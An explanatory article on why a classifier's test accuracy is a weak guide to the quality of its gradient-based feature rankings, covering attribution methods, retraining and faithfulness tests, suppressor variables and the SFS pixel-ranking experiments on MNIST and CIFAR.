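# Why test accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a classifier suits explanation or feature ranking

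## Accuracy, input gradients and feature rankings

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scan "tumour" or "healthy". The numbers in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, are the input's features. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. People usually choose between trained classifiers by test accuracy, also called held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training.

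Many people who choose the classifier with the highest test accuracy then use it to find out which features matter. They compute how fast its output changes as each feature changes slightly, and rank the features by the size of that rate. The most accurate classifier sometimes gives a worse ranking than a less accurate one would.

In *A scalable saliency-based Feature selection method with instance level information*, Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues (2019) ranked the pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. They did this twice, with a small three-layer network and with a larger, more accurate one. Then they trained the larger type of network on only the 39 top-ranked pixels of the 784. It reached 89.78% accuracy with the pixels ranked highest by the small network and 88.18% with those ranked highest by the larger network, which the researchers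 had not expected. Choosing the ranker (the classifier whose gradients produce the ranking) by test accuracy would therefore have led to a slightly worse set of pixels.

### What a classifier computes

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. The last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and input $x$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

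$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Image classifiers are mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid called a feature map. The same weights apply at every position, so one small grid can respond to a feature such as a vertical edge anywhere in the image. A layer usually has many such grids, each producing its own feature map. A non-linear step often follows, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

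Pooling layers then shrink the feature maps. Max-pooling replaces each small window with its largest value, and average-pooling replaces it with the mean. A 2 × 2 window holding 1, 0, 3 and 2 becomes 3 under max-pooling and 1.5 under average-pooling. The choice also affects how gradients pass back to the pixels.

Accuracy is a poor summary when one class is rare. In Dorothea, a benchmark dataset with about nine negative examples for every positive one, a program that always answers "negative" is right about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The always-negative program gives every example the same score, and ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5.

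A classifier overfits when it fits quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. The usual sign is higher accuracy on the training examples than on held-out ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes, Cancela and colleagues obtained training accuracy close to 100%, but test accuracy never reached 70%.

### From gradients to rankings

The input gradient is the rate at which a classifier's output changes as each input feature changes slightly. Its use as a measure of importance comes from linear models. If the score is $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, where $w_c$ holds one weight per feature and $b_c$ is a constant, then the gradient is simply $w_c$, and a feature with a large weight moves the score a lot. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

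$$S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made a saliency map by arranging the absolute values of this $w$ in the shape of the image. For colour images, it used the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, which is a large part of its appeal.

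A feature ranking for a single example orders the features by the absolute value of their gradients. If the gradients for three features are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.5, the second feature comes first, then the third, then the first. To rank features for a whole dataset, Cancela and colleagues added up the absolute gradients over all examples of each class, rescaled the totals so that every class counted equally, and summed over classes.

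Held-out accuracy depends only on which logit is largest at each test example. It doesn't measure how the output changes around that example, which determines the input gradient. Two classifiers can therefore predict the same label for every test example and still have quite different gradients there.

An attribution method is any procedure that scores each input feature's importance to a prediction. The gradient is the simplest such method, and four others recur in the studies that follow.

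Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (often a black image) to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The method deals with outputs that have levelled off. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the plain gradient is zero, as if the feature were irrelevant, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1.

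SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed it after noticing that partial derivatives can differ sharply between two images that a person could not tell apart. *Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values, which leaves a coarse heat map. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) works without gradients. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times, records the classifier's output each time, and averages the masks with those outputs as weights.

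### Three purposes for a ranking

Whether a ranking counts as bad depends on what someone wants it for.

One purpose is to explain a given model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives the example of a model that helps decide who gets a loan. A rejected applicant wants to know why this model's output led to a refusal, so a good explanation has to include whatever the model relied on, even if it was silly. The bank already uses this model, so there is no classifier to choose.

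Another purpose is to find which features carry information about the label. The same paper's example is biological data, where a researcher trains a model hoping to learn about the underlying relationship. The researcher is interested in that relationship rather than the model, and so is free to pick a different model. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that importance scores describe the fitted function $f$, so reading them as facts about the true relationship $F$ requires assuming that $f$ is close enough to $F$. High test accuracy is the usual evidence for that assumption, but the MNIST result suggests it is weaker evidence than it looks.

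The choice of model can matter even when the attribution method stays the same. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* compared a sparse linear model, whose training pushes many weights to zero, with a model that spreads credit among correlated features. Both were explained using a version of Shapley values, a credit-sharing rule from game theory. This version changes features without regard to their correlations. It recovered more of the true features from the model that spread credit. This makes sense because if two features carry the same information and a model uses only one of them, a faithful explanation of that model won't identify the other.

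A classifier can also be used to test an attribution method, but its faults can then be mistaken for the method's. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Some checks avoid this problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and, in a second test, trained networks on shuffled labels. A method whose maps barely change in these tests cannot be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed.

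These checks can reject a method, but passing them does not make its rankings right.

### How researchers score a ranking

The most direct way to score a ranking is to compare it with the ground-truth features, which are the features that experimenters built to determine the label. Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 feature selection contest, has 500 features, 20 of them relevant. One can count how many of those 20 appear in a ranking's top 20, or compute an AUROC with the relevant features as positives.

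*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on designed data may not have learned the intended rule, so an attribution that disagrees with the design could still describe the network correctly. Its solution is to design the network by hand as well. The objection matters when the aim is to test an attribution method. But when the aim is to find informative features, a network that learned the wrong rule is a bad ranker and should score poorly against the ground truth.

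Real photographs have no such ground truth. Researchers often use hand-drawn boxes around objects instead, but Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may recognise cows partly by the grass, in which case an accurate explanation would score worse for highlighting grass outside the box.

The retraining test doesn't require a known correct answer. An experimenter trains a new classifier with only the top-ranked features, or without them, and measures its accuracy. The MNIST comparison above kept only the top-ranked features. The best-known test that removes them is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018). They replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour value, then trained five networks from scratch on the altered images.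 The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall, and a random ranking serves as the control.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but an experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why it is needed. They removed a random 90% of the pixels from each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5%, while networks retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on, rather than from lost information. With retraining, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either, though a version that squares the gradients before averaging did much better.

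They also built a small artificial case with 16 features, of which four were informative:

$$x_j = 0.1\,a_j z + d_j\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_j \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, 16$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and the label is positive whenever $z$ is above zero. The fixed weight $a_j$ is non-zero only for the four informative features, $\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share in fixed proportions $d_j$, and $\epsilon_j$ is further noise. Hooker and colleagues removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

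The fall without retraining is only partly an artefact, though. A least-squares model puts weight on the 12 uninformative features to cancel the shared noise. These features matter to the model but carry no information about the label on their own, so a ranking that puts them high could describe the model accurately and still be a poor guide to the data.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the ranking. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution map is.

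Insertion and deletion curves keep the original classifier, so they stay closest to the aim of explaining a given model. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced them in this form. The deletion curve records the probability of the predicted class as features are removed, most important first. The insertion curve records it as features are added in the same order to an empty or blurred input. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall fast and the insertion curve rise fast. How to "remove" a pixel is a judgement call. Petsiuk and colleagues used constant values for deletion, since a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon.

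Subtracting one area from the other gives the faithfulness score, which Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use as their main measure. With $d$ features, and each area taken as an average over $d$ steps,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_{\text{ins}}(i) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_{\text{del}}(i)$$

where $p_{\text{ins}}(i)$ is the output with only the top $i$ features present and $p_{\text{del}}(i)$ is the output with the top $i$ features removed.

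Suppose an input has four features, A to D. The classifier's output for the predicted class is 0.1 when all four are missing. A adds 0.4, B adds 0.3, C adds 0.1 and D adds nothing, so the full input gives 0.9. For simplicity, "missing" means the same thing in both curves. The ranking A, B, C, D gives:

| Step | Present (insertion) | Output | Present (deletion) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | B, C, D | 0.5 |
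| 2 | A, B | 0.8 | C, D | 0.2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.9 | D | 0.1 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | none | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.775 | | 0.225 |

The faithfulness score is 0.775 − 0.225 = 0.55. The reverse ranking, D, C, B, A, has averages of 0.425 and 0.575, so its score is −0.15.

The score also depends on what replaces a missing feature. On one image network, Møller and colleagues found that RISE scored 0.267 when missing pixels were replaced with zeros and 0.198 when they were blurred, although the three attribution methods they compared kept the same order. The score depends on the classifier too. If every feature in the example above moved the output half as far, the same correct ranking would score 0.275. This dependence is a problem when someone uses the score to compare classifiers.

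## Mathematical examples of accurate classifiers with misleading gradients

Two classifiers that agree on every label can still rank the features in opposite orders, as an example with two features shows. Let $x_1$ be either +1 or −1, and let the label be the sign of $x_1$. The other feature, $x_2$, is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the label. Now compare two classifiers that answer "positive" whenever their score is above zero:

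$$h(x) = x_1 \qquad\qquad \hat h(x) = x_1 + 0.9\sin(6\pi x_2)$$

The sine term is never larger than 0.9, so it can't flip the sign, and both classifiers label every point correctly. Both have a gradient of 1 with respect to $x_1$. With respect to $x_2$, the gradient of $h$ is 0, while that of $\hat h$ is $5.4\pi\cos(6\pi x_2)$, whose absolute value averages 10.8. Ranking features by mean absolute gradient therefore puts the useful feature $x_1$ first for $h$, but $\hat h$ gives first place to $x_2$, which is useless.

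Switching from accuracy to AUROC doesn't help. Both classifiers score every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1. The training loss does differ at first, because it penalises low confidence in the right answer. With the usual logistic loss, $h$ has a loss of 0.31 on every example and $\hat h$ has a loss of up to 0.64. But if we multiply both classifiers' scores by 50, the worst loss for $\hat h$ drops below 0.01, and the ratio between its two gradients is unchanged.

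The problem is partly that the plain gradient measures local slope rather than total effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives $x_1$ a score of ±1 and $x_2$ a score of $0.9\sin(6\pi x_2)$, so it ranks $x_1$ first for every example. SmoothGrad also does well here. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the sine's positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, and the mean absolute gradient for $x_2$ falls from 10.8 to about 0.2.

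### The same labels with almost any gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that the labels a two-class classifier assigns barely constrain its gradients. For any such classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded above and below, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as the original but has the gradients of $g$ everywhere except in a strip along the decision boundary. The strip can be arbitrarily thin.

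The proof builds the new classifier by dividing the input space into regions where the original label is constant. In a positive region, the new score is $g$ minus its lowest value, plus a small positive constant $c$, so the score is always above zero. In a negative region, it is $g$ minus its highest value, minus $c$, so the score is always below zero. Adding a constant doesn't change a function's gradient, so the new classifier has the gradients of $g$ in both kinds of region. Inside the strip, the proof multiplies the score by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, so the pieces join without a jump.

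In the two-feature example, setting $g = 100x_2$ and $c = 1$ gives a new score of $100x_2 + 1$ when $x_1$ is +1 and $100x_2 - 101$ when $x_1$ is −1. Every label is still correct, but the gradient at every data point is 100 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_1$, the only feature that matters. With a baseline of zero and a very thin strip, integrated gradients still ranks $x_2$ first for about 99% of the positive examples.

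### How far retrained networks disagree

Black and colleagues then measured how much the gradients of ordinary networks vary. They trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, most of them from finance or medicine. Within each set of networks, they varied only the random initial weights or which single example they left out of the training data. For pairs of networks, they computed both saliency maps for the same test example and counted how many of the top five features the maps had in common. As a baseline, they compared a single network's maps for different test examples.

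For the five non-image datasets, the table gives the average share of the top five features that match. The baseline comes from the networks with different initial weights.

| Dataset | One network, different test examples (baseline) | Two networks, different initial weights | Two networks, different training example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
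| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The most striking case is Seizure, where networks trained with one example left out had nearly the same test accuracy (mean 97.6%, standard deviation 0.2 percentage points). Yet two of these networks shared, on average, little more than one of their top five features. When the initial weights differed, two networks' explanations of the same example agreed no better than one network's explanations of two different examples.

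Some of those maps may still be right. Each Seizure example is a series of 178 readings of electrical activity in the brain, and neighbouring readings probably carry much the same information, so two networks could rely on different readings and both be right. German Credit has a different complication. The dataset is small, accuracy was only about 73%, and for 57% of test examples at least two of the networks with different initial weights disagreed about the label itself. On Adult, pairs of networks shared about four of their top five features. So the instability is real, but its size depends heavily on the data.

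Black and colleagues propose training several networks and letting them vote. Their "selective ensemble" applies a statistical test to the vote and gives no answer when the leading label could have won by chance. With ten networks per ensemble and varying initial weights, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test example. The ensembles abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of examples, or 29% for German Credit. For explanations, Black and colleagues averaged the gradient maps of the networks in an ensemble, which on average doubled the agreement on their main measures of similarity.

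Maps that agree can still be wrong, however. Averaging cancels whatever differs from one network to the next, such as sine terms with different phases, but it keeps any error that all the networks share. The averaged map also describes the whole ensemble, so if a bank makes its decisions with one network, a map averaged over ten doesn't explain that network's decisions.

### Adding the same function to every logit

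The classifiers so far share their labels but not their probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, describe a change that preserves the probabilities too. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

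However, the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, it can make the gradient of a single logit look like anything.

Suppose the logits for two classes are $x_1$ and $-x_1$, and we add $10x_2$ to both. The first logit's gradient is now 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 10 with respect to $x_2$, although $x_2$ has no effect on either probability. Accuracy, AUROC, training loss and every other measure computed from the probabilities are unchanged, so they cannot be used to detect the difference, however much test data is available.

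This matters because many attribution methods, including the original saliency maps, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, start from a single logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in practice.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* alters VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet, without changing its probabilities. Heat maps computed from the altered network's logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

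The demonstration also points to the standard reply, which is to use gradients that the shift cannot touch. One option is the gradient of the probability:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every $\nabla S_k$ produces two extra terms, which cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. Another option is the difference between two logits. In the example above, $S_1 - S_2 = 2x_1$ with or without the added function, so the difference has gradient 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

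Using gradients of the probabilities works against this particular trick, but it has drawbacks. With two classes, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $P_1P_2$. This factor is 0.25 when both classes have probability 0.5 and about 0.0001 when one has probability 0.9999. It doesn't change the order of the features for a single example, but a ranking that adds up gradients over a whole dataset will mostly reflect the examples with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. Logit differences avoid this problem, though with many classes someone has to choose which two to compare.

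Explaining probabilities instead of logits may also work less well in practice. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods located the relevant region better when explaining logits than when explaining probabilities. The ambiguity of logit gradients evidently doesn't make them useless in networks that nobody has tampered with.

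The reply also doesn't address rapid oscillations like the sine in the opening example. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its gradient by up to $m\epsilon$ for each feature. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by up to 10 for each feature.

### Features that help by cancelling noise

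In the examples so far, the gradient gives weight to a feature that the classifier could have ignored without losing accuracy. A feature can also get weight because it cancels noise, as the uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data do. Sometimes a classifier can't reach high accuracy without such a feature.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two channels of a brain recording in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other contains only the disturbance. If the label is $y = \pm 1$ and the disturbance is $d$, the channels are $x_1 = y + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The classifier $x_1 - x_2$ is always right because it equals $y$. Its gradients are 1 and −1, so the two features rank equally by gradient size, even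 though $x_2$ is independent of the label. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor, because it helps a model suppress noise in another feature.

Suppose $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table shows what happens when a rule subtracts larger and larger multiples of $x_2$. The last column uses a different importance score, the covariance between each feature and the rule's output.

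| Rule | Accuracy | Gradient for $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ | Covariance for $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 69% | 0 | 0.80 |
| $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | 84% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $x_1 - 0.75x_2$ | 98% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The most accurate of these rules is also the one whose gradient assigns the most importance to $x_2$. Averaging over an ensemble wouldn't help, because every accurate linear rule has to subtract nearly all of $x_2$.

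Haufe and colleagues recommend the covariance score as a correction for linear models and call the result an activation pattern. The perfect rule outputs $y$ itself, which has covariance 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. With this score, the most accurate rule gives the best ranking, so whether accuracy helps or hurts a ranking can depend on the attribution method. One limitation is that, for a model fitted by least squares, the correction amounts to measuring how each feature varies with the label, one feature at a time, which a researcher could do without training a classifier.

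A suppressor can even come out on top. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best possible classifier for two features with correlated, normally distributed noise, where only $x_1$ depends on the label. The sizes of its weights satisfy

$$\frac{|w_2|}{|w_1|} = |c|\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. If the correlation is −0.8 and the variances are 1 and 0.15, the suppressor gets about twice the weight of the informative feature.

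Wilming and colleagues then derived the results of other attribution methods for this classifier. Integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and the common versions of Shapley values all give the suppressor some importance. Removing a feature and measuring how much the error grows, the idea behind deletion curves, does too. A good faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that a ranking excludes suppressors. The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero importance, including activation patterns, all used statistics of the data as well as the model.

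Whether it is a mistake to give $x_2$ credit depends on the question. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings of "irrelevant" that people often run together. Applied to the rule $x_1 - x_2$, with the same disturbance as before, they give different answers:

| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature on its own associated with the label? | Yes | No |
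| Does it add information once the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes |
| How far does the best possible accuracy fall without it? | From 100% to 50% | From 100% to 69% |
| Does the rule's output depend on it? | Yes | Yes |
| Would changing it change the true label? | No | No |

Raskutti and colleagues place saliency maps with the question about the rule's output, and for that question the gradient is right because the rule does use $x_2$. Someone choosing features for a later classifier should also keep $x_2$, since dropping it lowers accuracy by 31 percentage points. A surgeon looking for the source of a brain signal should not rely on the gradient. The last row shows a risk of basing advice on explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the real outcome.

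Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which rules out $x_2$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects that looking at features one at a time misses information that exists only in combination. Suppose the label is positive exactly when two coin tosses match. The two tosses together determine the label, but neither alone helps predict it, so a test of single features would rule out both, just as it rules out $x_2$.

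### Suppressors in images

The background of a photograph can act as a suppressor. It may carry no information about which object is present, but a network can use it to estimate the lighting and correct the object's brightness.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested for this effect with artificial 64 × 64 pixel images. Each contained T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, so they knew which pixels determined the label. The noise was independent across pixels in some datasets, but in others they smoothed it, so that background pixels shared noise with the pixels under the shape and became suppressors. They trained three kinds of classifier and applied 16 attribution methods.

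In most cases the explanations were worse on the smoothed backgrounds. This was clearest in a task where the shapes could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. The attribution methods placed more of the importance outside the shape, yet accuracy rose from 88.9% to 99.5% for a fully connected network and stayed at 100% for a convolutional one. A simple edge detector, which ignores the classifier, beat nearly all the attribution methods in this task.

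Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes so that the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy, and in this task the shapes were fainter on the smoothed backgrounds. Some of the drop could come from the fainter shapes. Clark and colleagues also found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task but less well on most of the others.

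### Whether trained networks resemble these examples

A mathematical construction shows what is possible, but networks trained in the usual way may not resemble it. This objection is strongest for the classifiers with arbitrary gradients. Training does not favor rapid oscillation in a useless feature, and the Adult networks show that retrained models can agree quite well. The Seizure networks are the best evidence against the objection, although redundant features may explain part of their disagreement.

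Srinivas and Fleuret themselves raise the objection that, if logit gradients could be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks look so orderly. They suggest that the logits also encode something about what typical images of each class look like. This would make the gradients informative about the data without making them a reliable account of how the network tells classes apart.

The objection is much weaker against suppressors, because ordinary training leads classifiers to use them. Any method that reduces the error of a linear rule on $x_1 = y + d$ and $x_2 = d$ will push the rule towards $x_1 - x_2$. Wilming and colleagues don't expect suppressors in real data always to be perfectly unrelated to the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may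 vary considerably between fields. It recommends testing attribution methods on simulated data that resemble the intended application and have known informative features.

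## A small network that ranked pixels better than a more accurate one

Unlike the constructed examples, the MNIST comparison by Cancela and colleagues uses two networks trained in the ordinary way on real images. They noticed the gap between accuracy and ranking quality while developing a feature selection method, and concluded that test accuracy is "not a good metric" for deciding whether a classifier suits this task.

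Their full results are more mixed. They ran the comparison on four image datasets, and the small network had a large and fairly consistent lead only on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Some of their best evidence against relying on test accuracy comes from a separate experiment without neural networks.

### How the algorithm ranks features

The method, saliency-based feature selection (SFS), trains a classifier and computes input gradients on the training examples. It differentiates a "gain function" rather than a logit or a probability.

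Training already uses gradients of the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. These gradients would be a poor basis for a ranking because they are largest when the classifier is wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. Cancela and colleagues wanted the opposite, so they defined the gain as

$$g = -\log(1 - p)$$

With two classes, let $D$ be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. Then

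$$\nabla(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla D \qquad\qquad \nabla g = p\,\nabla D$$

For a single example, both gradients rank the features in the same order. They differ in how much each example counts when SFS adds up gradients over a dataset. An example with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of 0.01 under the loss and 0.99 under the gain. If the classifier gets an example badly wrong, with $p = 0.01$, the weights are reversed.

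The gain depends only on probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit doesn't affect it. Gradients of a probability fade for confident predictions, and the gain mostly avoids this problem. But SFS caps $p$ at $1 - \epsilon$ inside the formula to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With the paper's default of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the weight starts to fall once $p$ passes 0.999 and is only about 0.1 at $p = 0.9999$.

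SFS then combines the examples class by class:

$$\sigma = \sum_c \frac{\sigma_c}{\lVert \sigma_c \rVert_1}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } c} \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x^{(i)}}\right|$$

Without the division, the larger class in an unbalanced dataset like Dorothea could decide most of the ranking.

In the last step, SFS removes features in rounds, keeping a share $\gamma$ of them each time. With $\gamma = 0$, it trains the classifier once, ranks all the features and stops. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it drops the lowest-ranked tenth by setting those features to zero in every example, then trains a new classifier from scratch and ranks the remaining features again. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 705 are left in the second round and 634 in the third. By the time SFS has ranked the last 40, it has trained 28 networks.

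SFS retrains the network repeatedly to handle redundant pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels carry the same information and the network splits its weight between them. Each looks half as important as it would alone, so a single pass may rank both below a less useful pixel. If SFS drops one of the pair, the next network can put the full weight on the other.

Repeated removal is slow. *E2E-FS* (Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos, 2020), a later paper that proposes a faster method, gives a time of about 32 hours for MNIST, compared with 99 minutes for a single pass.

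### Two rankers on four image datasets

The small ranker has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 feature maps, and a 2 × 2 max-pooling layer after each. It ends with a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer. The larger ranker is WRN-16-4, a wide residual network (WRN) with 16 layers. Residual networks add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. WRN-16-4 has no max-pooling layers.

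Cancela and colleagues had each network rank the features and then trained a new WRN-16-4 on only the top 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of them. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these shares are 39, 78, 196 and 392 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have three colour values per pixel, and each counts as a feature, so the shares are 153, 307, 768 and 1,536 of 3,072 features.

The table gives the new network's test accuracy, in per cent, when SFS used repeated removal with $\gamma = 0.9$.

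| Dataset | Ranker | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small network | 97.08 | 98.49 | 99.13 | 99.56 |
| MNIST | WRN | 96.76 | 98.62 | 99.10 | 99.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small network | 82.63 | 86.33 | 90.09 | 92.60 |
| Fashion-MNIST | WRN | 77.99 | 82.58 | 88.16 | 91.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 63.52 | 77.96 | 89.60 | 91.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN | 64.15 | 79.27 | 89.85 | 91.58 |
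| CIFAR-100 | Small network | 30.74 | 44.55 | 61.49 | 66.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN | 27.88 | 44.45 | 62.83 | 67.22 |

The small network gave the better ranking in only nine of the 16 comparisons. It led at every pixel count on Fashion-MNIST, by 4.64 percentage points at the smallest count. The WRN led at every count on CIFAR-10, at 78 pixels on MNIST, and at the two larger counts on CIFAR-100.

With a single pass ($\gamma = 0$), the small network again won nine of 16, but not the same nine. The next table shows its lead over the WRN in percentage points; a negative number means the WRN's ranking was better.

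| Dataset | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.68 | 8.33 | 3.73 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.97 | 12.07 | −1.24 | −1.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.13 | −3.72 | −3.99 | −2.94 |

With 307 features on CIFAR-10, the small network's ranking was 12 points better with a single pass but 1.3 points worse with repeated removal. At the smallest feature counts, the choice of $\gamma$ usually mattered more than the choice of network. With 39 pixels of Fashion-MNIST, repeated removal raised the small network's result from 67.85% to 82.63%, while switching networks changed the result by less than five points with either a single pass or repeated removal.

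Many of these gaps are too small to interpret, and the paper gives no error bars for them. For a rough comparison, *E2E-FS* reports spreads for two versions of its own selection method on the same datasets with the same final classifier. At the smallest feature count, the spreads are ±0.53 and ±3.81 points on MNIST, ±0.44 and ±3.34 on Fashion-MNIST, ±0.87 and ±0.32 on CIFAR-10, and ±0.45 and ±1.00 on CIFAR-100. If SFS varies about as much, the MNIST gap of 0.32 points at $\gamma = 0.9$ and the CIFAR-10 gap of 0.63 could easily be chance. The Fashion-MNIST gap of 4.64 and the CIFAR-100 gap of 2.86 are harder to attribute to chance.

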